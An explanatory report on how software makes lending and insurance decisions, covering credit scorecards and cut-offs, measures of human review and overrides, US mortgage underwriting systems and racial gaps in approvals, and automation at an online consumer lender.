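# Automated decisions in lending and insurance: what software decides and how much people review

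## How software decides on loans and insurance, and what counts as human review

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person or a firm by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Banks use these systems for underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. Insurers use them to decide whom to cover and at what price (also called underwriting), to pay claims and, in health insurance, to handle prior authorization, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient gets it. Most of this software is simple by the standards of current AI and consists of written rules and narrow statistical models, each for a single product. Firms are now adding AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps, can act in other software and usually run on a language model.

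In debates about AI, some argue that people are already delegating decisions to software, partly by design and partly because human review has become a formality. Lending and insurance offer a test of that claim because firms there have let software make decisions for decades and keep records of the results.

For most of the history of lending, a loan officer read the application and made a judgment. Statistical credit scoring began to replace that judgment in the late 1950s. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, traces the commercial version to Fair, Isaac & Company, a small California firm that wrote about the idea to fifty of the largest American consumer lenders. Only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. By 1958 it had the first commercial scorecards, which were printed cards. A clerk asked each question, looked up the answer on the card,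 wrote down the points and added them up. Managers set the total that an applicant needed. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and the method later spread to mortgages and small-business loans. Loan officers still decided on multimillion-dollar loans to large companies, because those loans are too few and too different from one another for a formula.

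### The parts of a decision system

A lender bases its decision on the application form, its own records of the customer and a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories from lenders and sells them. Bureau files have gaps and errors, partly because American lenders report to the bureaus voluntarily and do not always report to all of them. A formula uses any mistakes in a file as if they were correct, whereas a loan officer who reads the file at least has a chance to notice them, as the Federal Reserve pointed out.

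The next part is the model, very often a scorecard, which is a statistical formula that turns facts about an applicant into a number ranking the risk of default or loss. To build one, analysts sort a sample of old accounts into good and bad, then look for facts known on the day of application that separate the two groups. According to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's manual on credit card lending, a sample normally has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The FDIC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures deposits at US banks and examines many of them. The chapter dates from March 2007, but a later FDIC guide still lists that manual as the examiners' primary reference for card banks. Because the rejected applicants never got a loan, analysts have to guess whether they would have repaid it.

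Whoever builds a credit model also has to define a "bad" loan. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and the borrower had never been more than 30 days late, and as bad if the borrower fell 60 days behind within the first 18 months or the lender wrote the loan off. A loan whose borrower was at worst 45 days late fits neither definition. Other lenders use different definitions, and a model that predicts "bad" loans under one definition may do worse under another.

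Lenders use written policy rules alongside the score. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, gives the example of a bankruptcy in the bureau file, which a bank may consider separately from the score. In a score, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but under a rule, an applicant whose debts exceed a set share of income can fail regardless of the rest of the file.

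The lender then sets a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes, for example from decline to approve. Many lenders set two, automatically approving applicants above the upper one and declining those below the lower one. Some card lenders score each applicant twice, once from the application and once from the credit bureau file. They accept people who pass both tests and reject people who fail both. For applicants who pass only one, the lender must work out from past losses which combinations of scores to accept.

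Cases that the software does not settle go to a member of staff, which is called referral. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a system will refer every difficult case. A system can register high uncertainty and still continue because nobody gave it a mechanism for handing the case over. If a bank wants a person to look at every application where the stated income conflicts with the payroll record, someone has to write a rule that refers those applications.

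The outcome of an application is an approval or a refusal, often with an amount and a price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A 3% chance of default is a prediction. The word "decline" on a loan officer's screen is a recommendation, and it becomes a decision once it binds the bank. Execution is sending the applicant a letter or transferring the money. Some lenders let software do all four in a few seconds, while others use it only for the prediction.

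The last part is the appeal, where the applicant asks someone to reconsider the decision. Insurance decisions have the same parts, with different data and outcomes. A life insurer uses answers about health to set a premium. A claims system takes in photographs of a dented car and either issues a payment or refers the claim to an adjuster, the employee who assesses damage.

### A scorecard with numbers

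*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) gives part of a small scorecard of the kind lenders use. An applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, one who has been late once gets −13, and one who has been late twice or more gets −29. A monthly income of up to 3,000 adds −4 points, and one above 10,000 adds 5. A single late payment therefore lowers the score by 21 points, while moving from the lowest income band to the highest raises it by 9. On these two factors alone, a high earner with one late payment (−8) ranks below a low earner with none (4).

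Points mean little until someone ties them to odds, the number of borrowers who repay for each one who does not. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives the usual formula:

Score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. It appears because logistic regression, the statistical method commonly used to build scorecards, estimates ln(odds) as a sum of contributions, one from each fact about the applicant. Multiplying each contribution by the factor gives points that a clerk or a few lines of code can add up.

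Suppose a lender wants every 20 points to double the odds, and a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the logarithm of the odds, so the factor is 20/ln 2, or about 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. On this scale, a score of 620 means odds of 60 to 1, and 580 means 15 to 1.

The lender earns $500 on a loan the borrower repays and loses $7,500 on one that goes bad, so it takes 15 good loans to cover one bad loan. The lender therefore breaks even at odds of 15 to 1, which is a score of 580 on this scale.

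| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default | Expected result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% | −$441 |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | $0 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | +$242 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | +$369 |

A cut-off of 600 would exclude borrowers between 580 and 600 on whom the lender could expect to make money, while a cut-off of 560 would let in borrowers on whom it could expect to lose money. In practice, managers also consider marketing and servicing costs and how fast they want to grow. But the cut-off still depends heavily on a few inputs that people choose. If the loss on a bad loan doubles to $15,000, the break-even odds also double and the cut-off rises to 600. The lender then refuses everyone who scores between 580 and 600, even though their own circumstances haven't changed.

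All of this depends on the odds being right. The FDIC gives the example of a bank whose chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers at a certain score will default, when 5 in 20 actually do. The odds of repayment are then 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. On the scale above, that is an error of about 53 points, easily enough to turn a profitable cut-off into a ruinous one. Lenders correct for this by calibration, in which they compare predicted with actual defaults and adjust.

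Newer models end up on the same kind of scale. Sinay and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, one that combines many small decision trees, on about 117,000 loans. Lenders' staff are used to familiar scores, so the researchers converted the model's output, a number between 0 and 1, to a scale on which 650 was meant to represent odds of about 4.7 to 1 and each additional 30 points to double the odds. With the conventional straight-line conversion, loans scoring around 650 actually had odds of 6.6 to 1. With a curved conversion, the odds were 4.3 to 1. A bank that switched models but kept its old cut-off could therefore accept different applicants because of the conversion alone.

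Whether a scorecard counts as "AI" is unsettled. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but it defines an AI system by its capability to infer, and Poretschkin finds the European Commission's guidelines unclear on whether logistic regression qualifies. On one reading, a model falls outside the definition if people fix its form in advance and use data only to set the coefficients, while on another, fitting the coefficients already counts as inference. The question matters beyond the law because a bank that answers "no" to a survey question about AI may still let a formula decide nearly all its card applications.

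### Where people can act

People make the most influential decisions before anyone applies. They choose the data, define a bad loan, write the policy rules and set the cut-off, and those choices then apply to every case. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count this work as human review. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO reasons that designers finish their work before any real-world decision, so they cannot directly influence a specific outcome. This matters because the law treats solely automated decisions as a separate category, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) defines as decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

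At the other extreme, the software scores each application and recommends a decision, but an employee must approve it before it takes effect. People usually picture this arrangement when they hear that a human makes the final decision. It is expensive because staff costs grow with every application, while the cost of running a formula barely changes.

Referral is a compromise between full automation and human review of every application. Staff see only the cases that the rules send them, so the choice of rules determines which of the software's mistakes they can correct. If a bank refers only applicants who score just below the cut-off, its staff can approve some people whom the formula would reject, but they never see the applicants it wrongly approved.

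Auditors take a sample of finished cases, perhaps a few hundred out of many thousands, and check whether the software followed policy and whether the policy produced sensible results. They can find patterns that don't show in a single file, such as a rule that gives wrong results for self-employed people. But an audit helps an applicant who was wrongly refused only if the bank reopens the case. An appeal deals with one person's case, and only if that person knows they can object and takes the trouble to do so.

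A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it acts on its own while a person watches and steps in on exceptions. Many lenders mix the two. A bank that refers 100 of every 1,000 applications to staff has people in the loop for those 100. For the other 900 it has, at most, someone on the loop, such as a manager who notices that refusals doubled the day before and can switch the system off, but who never saw any of the applicants.

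Neither phrase settles whether the person makes any difference. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality. Drawing on earlier research, it lists four conditions for oversight to work:

- The system gives the reviewer a means to step in and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to judge the system's output.
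- The reviewer has real authority to decide otherwise.
- The reviewer's intentions fit the job, so that the aim is a fair decision and not, for instance, a quick one.

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS reasons that if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, even if a person signs it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system operates on its own and to design their controls accordingly.

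An organisation can appear to meet these conditions when it does not. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to change the result. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The law firm DLA Piper sees the same problem in companies, where a governance document may require human review while the actual workflow gives the reviewer little time. Wagner (2025) suggests examining the reviewer's options, data and time, and who is liable for the result, rather than relying on the label "human review". In a checklist for organisations, the EDPS (2026) calls for heavier and more formal oversight of high-risk decisions and accepts a lighter approach for the rest.

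Data protection authorities and bank examiners disagree about overrides, which are decisions by staff that depart from what the software recommended. Data protection authorities treat the power to override as a safeguard, and they want staff who can use it without fearing for their jobs. Bank examiners are warier. The FDIC tells its examiners that a bank with a high volume of overrides might as well have no cut-off score. Once staff approve many applicants whom the model would reject, the odds of repayment that the bank used to set its prices no longer describe its loans. The FDIC distinguishes three reasons for an override: staff may know something that the score leaves out, management may have set a special rule for some type of application, or the reviewer may trust a hunch. Acting on information that the score leaves out looks like what human review is for. Hunches are hard to defend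 unless the bank checks a year or two later whether they were right, and examiners do expect banks to track how overridden loans perform.

### Measuring automation

Straight-through processing means handling a case from application or claim to outcome with no action by staff. The automation rate is the share of cases a firm handles this way, and it depends on which cases go into the denominator.

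For example, a lender might receive 1,000 applications. Its software declines 760, approves 140 and refers the other 100 to staff, who approve 60 and decline 40.

| | By software | By staff | Total | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| Refused | 760 | 40 | 800 | 95% |
| All decisions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

The lender can truthfully say that it automates 90% of its decisions, that software approves 70% of its loans, or that no person looked at 95% of the applications it refused. An advertisement to borrowers will probably feature the approvals, and a regulator worried about unfair refusals should ask about the 95%. The 90% figure alone doesn't show the difference between approvals and refusals, or that most of the automated decisions are refusals.

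Software's share changes again when it is measured by the amount lent. If the loans that software approves average $10,000 and the ones that staff approve average $40,000, software approves $1.4 million out of $3.8 million, or 37% of the lending. The example also assumes that no employee works on the 900 cases that software decides. If an employee phones 50 of the 140 approved borrowers to check a payslip, software still makes 90% of the decisions, but only 850 cases are completed without staff involvement, so the automation rate is 85%.

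Override rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose the software recommends declining 70 of the 100 referred cases and approving the other 30. Staff approve 35 of the 70 and decline 5 of the 30, which makes 40 overrides. The FDIC divides overrides by all applicants, here 1,000, which gives 4% and suggests that staff have little effect. Dividing by the 100 cases that staff saw gives 40%, which suggests that they often disagree with the software. The FDIC also calculates a separate rate for each direction. Low-side overrides are approvals of applicants below the cut-off, here 35 out of 830, or 4.2%. High-side overrides are refusals of applicants above it, here 5 out of 170, or 2.9%. If a system refers cases without a recommendation, it has no overrides to count, even if staff decide many of its cases.

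Time per case is useful evidence of how thorough a review was, but only if it measures the reviewer's time. The FDIC measures processing time from when the application is received to when the applicant hears the decision, so its figure shows how long the applicant waits. Two reviewers who clear the 100 referrals in a seven-hour day spend an average of 8.4 minutes on each. Dividing the same work by all 1,000 applications gives about 50 seconds, which is misleading because the reviewers saw only the 100 referrals.

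The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal. Suppose 16 of the 800 refused applicants appeal and 8 win. The reversal rate is 50%, but the lender has changed only 1% of its refusals. Neither percentage measures how many of the 800 refusals were mistakes. Applicants choose whether to appeal, so the 16 are not a random sample, and the error rate among the other 784 is unknown until someone reviews their files.

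## Mortgage underwriting software in the United States

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor (LPA) screen a large share of American mortgage applications. Neither company lends to homebuyers. They buy loans from banks and other lenders, which gives those lenders money to lend again, and package the loans into securities. On its product page, *The mortgage industry's leading underwriting system*, Fannie Mae cites 30 years of digital underwriting, which puts the start in the mid-1990s. Freddie Mac's system dates from the same years and was long called Loan Prospector.

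Companies that buy mortgages depend on lenders to approve sound loans, but a lender that sells a mortgage within weeks has less reason to care whether the borrower is still paying years later. Written guidelines help, but underwriters at different lenders interpret them differently. The programs let the buyer apply one standard to every loan before it closes.

### What goes in and what comes back

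The lender enters the data from the standard application form and orders a credit report. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to make the first submission before the loan closes, and to update and resubmit the file if the borrower's details change.

Fannie Mae publishes the factors that its Desktop Underwriter (DU) software considers but keeps the formula secret. From the credit report, DU takes the length of the borrower's credit history, late payments, foreclosures, recent credit inquiries and the share of available card credit in use. From the application it takes, among other things, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value), the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income), savings, the type of property and whether there is a co-borrower. As in a scorecard, strength in one factor can offset weakness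 in another. DU does not use race, gender or neighborhood as inputs.

DU then answers two questions, whether the risk is acceptable and whether the loan fits Fannie Mae's rules:

- Approve/Eligible means yes to both.
- Approve/Ineligible means that the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks some other rule, such as the limit on loan size.
- Refer with Caution means that the risk is too high for Fannie Mae to buy the loan on DU's assessment.
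- Out of Scope means that DU cannot assess this kind of loan.

LPA sorts loans by risk into two classes, Accept and Caution, as Freddie Mac's *Methods of underwriting* (2017) explains.

A DU approval holds only if the lender verifies the facts listed in DU's report, such as the borrower's employment or bank balance. The report can also contain warnings that don't change the recommendation. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes one that appears when a lender has resubmitted a file unusually often, a possible sign that someone is adjusting the data until the software approves the loan.

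### Why two systems set policy for thousands of lenders

Neither recommendation binds the lender. A bank may refuse an applicant whom DU approves, and it may lend to one whom DU turns down if it keeps the loan or finds another buyer. But most lenders want to be able to sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so they adopt those companies' standards. Lenders also use the software for loans they don't plan to sell. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that lenders had run 77% of the loans they kept on their own books through one of the government-related systems.

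Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac write the rules under the supervision of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which has also controlled both companies through conservatorship since the 2008 financial crisis. A change to the software reaches every lender at once. In *Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026), Fannie Mae announced new minimum risk standards for files created from June 27, 2026, and said it expected a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible results. An applicant with the same income, debts and house could therefore get a different answer on June 27 than on June 26 at any lender that uses DU.

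### What the underwriter still does

An underwriter makes the final credit decision, working in a separate department from the loan officer who deals with the borrower. The underwriter sees the software's findings and the documents behind the application. Fannie Mae requires the lender to confirm that the data are accurate, to meet DU's conditions and to look for damaging information that DU did not analyze. If the credit report shows a foreclosure that DU missed, the lender must check whether enough time has passed since the foreclosure under Fannie Mae's rules. The lender must also decide differently from DU if the file justifies it.

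A Refer with Caution result leaves the underwriter several options. If the credit report contains a serious error, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* tells the underwriter to have it corrected and resubmit the file. If there is no time for that, or if unusual circumstances caused the bad credit, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, provided that the loan product allows it. The underwriter then applies Fannie Mae's written standards for manual loans instead of DU's assessment. Freddie Mac also encourages lenders to keep working on a loan after a Caution result, which its *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* says "is not rejection". For loans that come close to an Accept, its *Loan Product Advisor FAQ* describes messages suggesting a change in income, down payment or reserves that could change the result. Lenders' staff therefore spend some of their time looking for a version of the loan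 that the software will approve.

Software is also taking over some of the checking of borrowers' finances. DU can compare the stated income with payroll records or deposits in the borrower's bank account, and since June 2026 it has accepted a shorter history of deposits. Freddie Mac's *LPA March 2026 Release Notes* (2026) extend automated income assessment to the borrower's rental income, using tax records. In the same month, Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026) dropped a broad requirement that lenders write up their analysis of the borrower's income and assets. Fannie Mae reports, based on its internal data, that loans with at least one digitally validated item are 33% less likely to have defects. The difference may partly reflect which borrowers lenders validate this way, since a salaried employee with one bank account is easier to check than someone with three small businesses.

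The lender's incentive to look further has weakened too. When a lender sells a loan, it makes promises about the loan's quality and may have to buy the loan back if they are false. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) relaxed one of these promises. If DU approves a loan and grants relief from this promise, Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for debts the borrower failed to disclose, except those secured by real estate. The lender must still look for such debts before closing, but if it discovers afterward that the borrower had taken out a car loan, it no longer has to underwrite the mortgage again.

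### Appraisal waivers

Software also decides whether the house needs an appraisal. An appraiser normally inspects the property, compares it with recent sales nearby and estimates its value. The lender needs this estimate because it can sell the house if the borrower stops paying. For some loans, DU offers to accept the value the lender submitted without an appraisal, which Fannie Mae calls "value acceptance". Freddie Mac's version in LPA is automated collateral evaluation, or ACE. The lender can still order an appraisal, but skipping it saves the borrower money and time.

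This second decision affects the first because the house's value is an input to the credit assessment. Suppose a borrower wants $240,000 for a house that the lender values at $300,000, which gives a loan-to-value ratio of 80%. If the house is really worth $270,000, the ratio is 89%, and the loan is riskier than the one the software assessed. An appraiser might have caught the difference, though appraisers also make mistakes. Bhutta and colleagues name a low appraisal as one reason lenders refuse loans that the software has approved, so a waiver removes one way a person's finding could reverse the software's approval.

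### How often lenders depart from the software

The best evidence on what lenders do with the recommendations comes from the same study, which Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three economists at the Federal Reserve, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. They used confidential data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which since 2018 has covered credit scores, debt ratios and the software's recommendation as well as the lender's decision. From nearly 15 million applications made in 2018 and 2019, they kept the 8,975,213 that were for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans and had gone through DU, LPA or the scorecard of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to borrowers with small down payments. They excluded applications that the borrower withdrew or never completed.

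The software turned down 6% of these applications and lenders turned down 10%. The two disagreed in 9% of cases. Lenders refused about 7% of the applicants whom the software approved, and they approved about 40% of those it did not. Applied to 1,000 applications, these rounded rates give the following picture:

| Software's result | Applications | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|---|
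| Approved | 940 | 874 | 66 |
| Not approved | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 898 | 102 |

Although lenders and the software disagreed in only 9% of cases, nearly two-thirds of the lenders' refusals (66 of 102) went to people the software had approved.

Lenders and the software sometimes reach different decisions for reasons other than how they assess risk. The lender decides later and often has more information by then, for instance that the borrower's employer would not confirm the salary. The study's "not approved" category also includes loans that had acceptable risk but broke a programme rule, and a bank that makes such a loan isn't disputing the risk assessment. Other disagreements come from overlays, which are standards a lender adds to those in the software. A lender that fears having to buy loans back may require a higher credit score than DU does. Managers set an overlay once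 for all applicants, as they do a cut-off.

The overlays seem to have reduced risk. Bhutta and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused White applicants, compared with other lenders that had similar applicants. They matched 48 lenders to repayment records for FHA and veterans' loans. The stricter lenders had fewer loans that fell 60 days behind within a year, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and debt ratios. So lenders were detecting risk that the scores and ratios missed, though the data cannot separate an underwriter's judgment from a stricter written rule.

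### Racial gaps with and without human discretion

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The software, which takes no account of race, recommended refusing 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, a gap almost as large. If underwriters were using their discretion to discriminate, the gap in the software's recommendations should be much smaller.

The next table gives the gaps relative to White applicants in percentage points. The adjusted columns compare applicants at the same lender with similar credit scores, incomes, debts and loans. The adjusted figure for lenders also accounts for the software's recommendation.

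| Applicants | Lenders, raw | Software, raw | Lenders, adjusted | Software, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.1 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

If lenders had followed the software, the gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants would have narrowed from 9.1 percentage points to 8.5. But the ratio of the two rates would have risen, because the software refused fewer people overall. Lenders refused Black applicants a little over twice as often as White applicants, and the software refused them more than two and a half times as often.

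In the study, discrimination in the decision itself could explain at most the adjusted gap of 2 points for Black applicants, and Bhutta and colleagues think its effect is smaller. The software has information that their data lack, such as the applicant's savings, and it rated Black applicants as somewhat riskier than White applicants who looked the same in the data. The unexplained gap was also much larger at the strictest third of lenders (3.8 points) than at lenient ones (0.7 points), which is consistent with strict standards on unrecorded factors causing part of it. The gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at online lenders that had automated more of the process. A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s by Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

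Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Either reason can be true and still reflect unequal treatment if loan officers give some applicants less help with the paperwork. A survey of people who got a mortgage suggests that this happens. Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Lenders also cited credit history and debt ratios for some of the extra refusals, even though the comparison already adjusted for credit scores and debt. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that often do this, though they note possible innocent explanations, such as a lender reporting only one of several reasons.

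The main objection to the study is that software that ignores race can still pass on the effects of discrimination. People who have faced discrimination from employers may have lower savings and more late payments, and DU counts both. The data may also be worse for some groups than for others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines how errors and gaps in credit scores contribute to unequal outcomes in the mortgage market. A person with one credit card and one missed payment may look much riskier than a person with ten accounts and the same missed payment, because the first person's file contains little else.

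Bhutta and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the differences in credit risk can stem partly from discrimination elsewhere and from past unequal treatment whose effects pass down through families. They examined only whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race. They conclude that stricter enforcement of the law against such treatment would do little to close the gap, and that better credit data or help with building credit might do more. They add that overlays can affect minority applicants more and may be difficult to justify when the government carries most of the risk.

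That answer holds for the question the study addressed, but it doesn't show that the software is fair. Adjusting for DU's recommendation treats it as a legitimate measure of risk, so the adjusted gap excludes any unfairness in the recommendation itself. The study does show that by 2018 most of the racial gap was already present in the software's results, before an underwriter made the final decision.

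### Credit scores since 2025

Until November 2025, a borrower applying alone needed a credit score of at least 620 for a loan that went through DU. Fannie Mae then replaced that minimum with a standard based on DU's own evaluation of the credit report (*Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update*, 2025). Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

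The new standard can help people with short credit histories, whom a single score may describe badly. Anyone could look up the old minimum of 620 and compare it with their own score, but the threshold inside DU is not public. When Fannie Mae tightened its minimum risk standards in June 2026, it told lenders the direction and rough size of the change but gave no new figure that a borrower could check. Other firms apply the new policy with exceptions. Pennymac, which buys loans from smaller lenders, dropped the minimum for most of its Fannie Mae products but kept 620 for one refinancing programme (*Announcement 25-119*, 2025).

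Credit scores still affect what a loan costs, and lenders can now choose which score to use. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only older versions of the FICO score. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) announces that all of the company's lenders can use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, from September 9, 2026, after a trial with a limited group. The Mortgage Reports, a consumer site, says the change also covers Freddie Mac. The lender picks one of the two scores for each loan and must use it for every borrower on that loan. FHFA has approved a newer FICO score, 10T, but Fannie Mae does not yet use it.

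### AI agents in mortgage processing

Vendors are now selling AI agents for the work surrounding the credit decision. *Digital Mortgage 2026 showcase* (Martinez, 2026) lists 20 AI products that companies demonstrated to lenders in eight-minute presentations in September 2026. Some of the products are meant to automate entire workflows. *Vendor AI advances point to faster loan processing options* (Lee, 2026) reports on new tools for processing loans and verifying borrowers' information. Demonstrations and product launches are weak evidence that lenders use these products, and they do not show how many loans an agent has handled from start to finish. Fannie Mae now issues DU's findings in a format that other software can process directly, so an agent could read the list of conditions and start collecting documents.

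The rules on what an agent may decide are less clear than the rules for DU. Fannie Mae's guide requires "prudent underwriting judgment" from the lender but does not explicitly require an employee to carry out each check. Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor® Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) refers to the "individuals" who make the final lending decision, which suggests a person, at least for loans that LPA did not accept. *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade group, supports keeping a human in the loop. The association's white paper cites the SAFE Act, which requires people who take mortgage applications or negotiate terms to register or hold a license. An agent that discusses interest rates with a borrower comes close to doing that work.

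Even an agent with no authority to approve anything could influence the outcome, because it may choose which income documents to submit and how to enter them. Agents built on language models also read documents that reveal far more about a person than DU's inputs do. In 2024, Bowen, Price and colleagues tested commercial language models on real loan applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended different approvals and interest rates for Black and White applicants. The newer models lenders have now may behave differently. But a lender can keep race out of a scorecard by omitting the variable, which is much harder with a model that reads the borrower's name, address and bank statements.

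## Consumer and small-business loans granted without a loan officer

An underwriter still makes the final decision on an American mortgage, but many smaller loans are made without one. On a loan of a few thousand dollars, an hour of an employee's time can use up much of the lender's profit, and there is no house to appraise. Borrowers can also switch to another lender in minutes if the answer takes too long.

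Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, runs an online marketplace where more than 100 banks and credit unions use its models to lend to consumers, according to Upstart (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it arranged 558,014 loans worth $4.2 billion, an average of about $7,600 each. Unsecured loans, which have no house or car as collateral, brought in more than 90% of its fee revenue.

### From application to payment at Upstart

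An applicant requests a rate online and enters personal, employment and financial details. If a lender on the platform would accept the applicant, the software shows one or more offers within moments. The applicant picks one, then goes through identity and income checks. Upstart (2020) described the same order of steps to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending. Final approval also depends on a hard credit inquiry, a full credit-file check that other lenders can see. Upstart's *AI-powered lending* says the money can arrive the next business day.

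Upstart's model uses far more facts than a printed scorecard could. Besides the credit file, Upstart lists employment history and education among the model's inputs, though it requires no minimum level of education. The company says on its website that the model uses more than 2,500 variables and that it trained the model on 110 million monthly repayment events.

Lenders lack repayment records for the applicants they reject. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* describes a partial remedy, used in a model released at the end of 2025. The company matched past applicants to similar loans they later took from other lenders, and added those loans to its training data. It reports that accuracy improved over 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on the rest. The method doesn't cover people whom every lender refused, because they have no loan to match.

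The software then turns its predictions into an interest rate. Take a one-year loan that the borrower repays in a single payment, and assume that a borrower who defaults pays nothing. If d is the chance of default, r the interest rate and y the return the lender wants, the lender needs

(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1 + y

For a lender to earn a 10% return, a borrower with a 5% chance of default must pay 15.8% interest, and one with a 10% chance must pay 22.2%. Real loans have monthly payments, so the timing of a default matters too. A borrower who stops paying in the second month of a three-year loan still owes nearly all of it, while one who stops in the 34th month owes very little. Upstart's model therefore predicts the chance of default separately for each month.

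It also predicts early repayment, which can cost a lender money even though the lender gets the whole loan back. Suppose making a $1,000 loan costs the lender $30, including Upstart's fee. At 15.8%, a borrower who repays after one month has paid only about $13 in interest. The interest rate has to cover this risk.

Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, gives some evidence on how well these predictions work. The company expects personal loans made in five of the 12 quarters from spring 2023 to early 2026 to return less than their target, although an equal investment in all 12 quarters should earn about the 10.8% that investors were aiming for. The figures for the later quarters are forecasts, because those loans still have years of payments left.

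The filing also includes an index of how much the economy is adding to borrowers' risk. It stood at about 1.5 in June 2026, or roughly 50% more risk than in the baseline. In the simplified example, that would raise a 4% chance of default to 6% and the interest rate from 14.6% to 17.0%, with no change in the borrower's own file.

There is less independent evidence on who benefits. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) uses records from a large online lender to compare its decisions, which drew on alternative data, with those of a traditional model that the lender kept for reporting to regulators. The traditional model would have made rejection 70% more likely. The borrowers who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

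### What Upstart's 91% counts

Upstart reports in a filing that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier. It defines these as loans "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company". For personal loans, "end-to-end" runs from the first rate request until the money is paid out. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it stops at approval, because local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money is paid out. The figure excludes Cash Line, a new product that lets customers draw repeatedly on one approved credit line.

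The 91% figure excludes refused applicants. Only 19.7% of the rate requests that Upstart considered legitimate led to a loan, which implies roughly 2.8 million requests, more than 2 million of which ended without a loan. Some of those applicants were turned down, some disliked the rate and some gave up during the checks, and the filing doesn't separate them. Software probably made nearly all the refusals, since applicants get an answer almost at once, but the 91% figure isn't evidence of that. Upstart plans to stop publishing this conversion rate in 2027, so outsiders will lose even this rough measure.

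The figure can also understate the software's role, because the 91% excludes loans for which an employee checked a payslip, even though the model assessed the risk and set the price. Upstart blurs the difference between automated evaluation and a fully automated process on its consumer website, where it says that about 91% of the loans it handles "are evaluated automatically".

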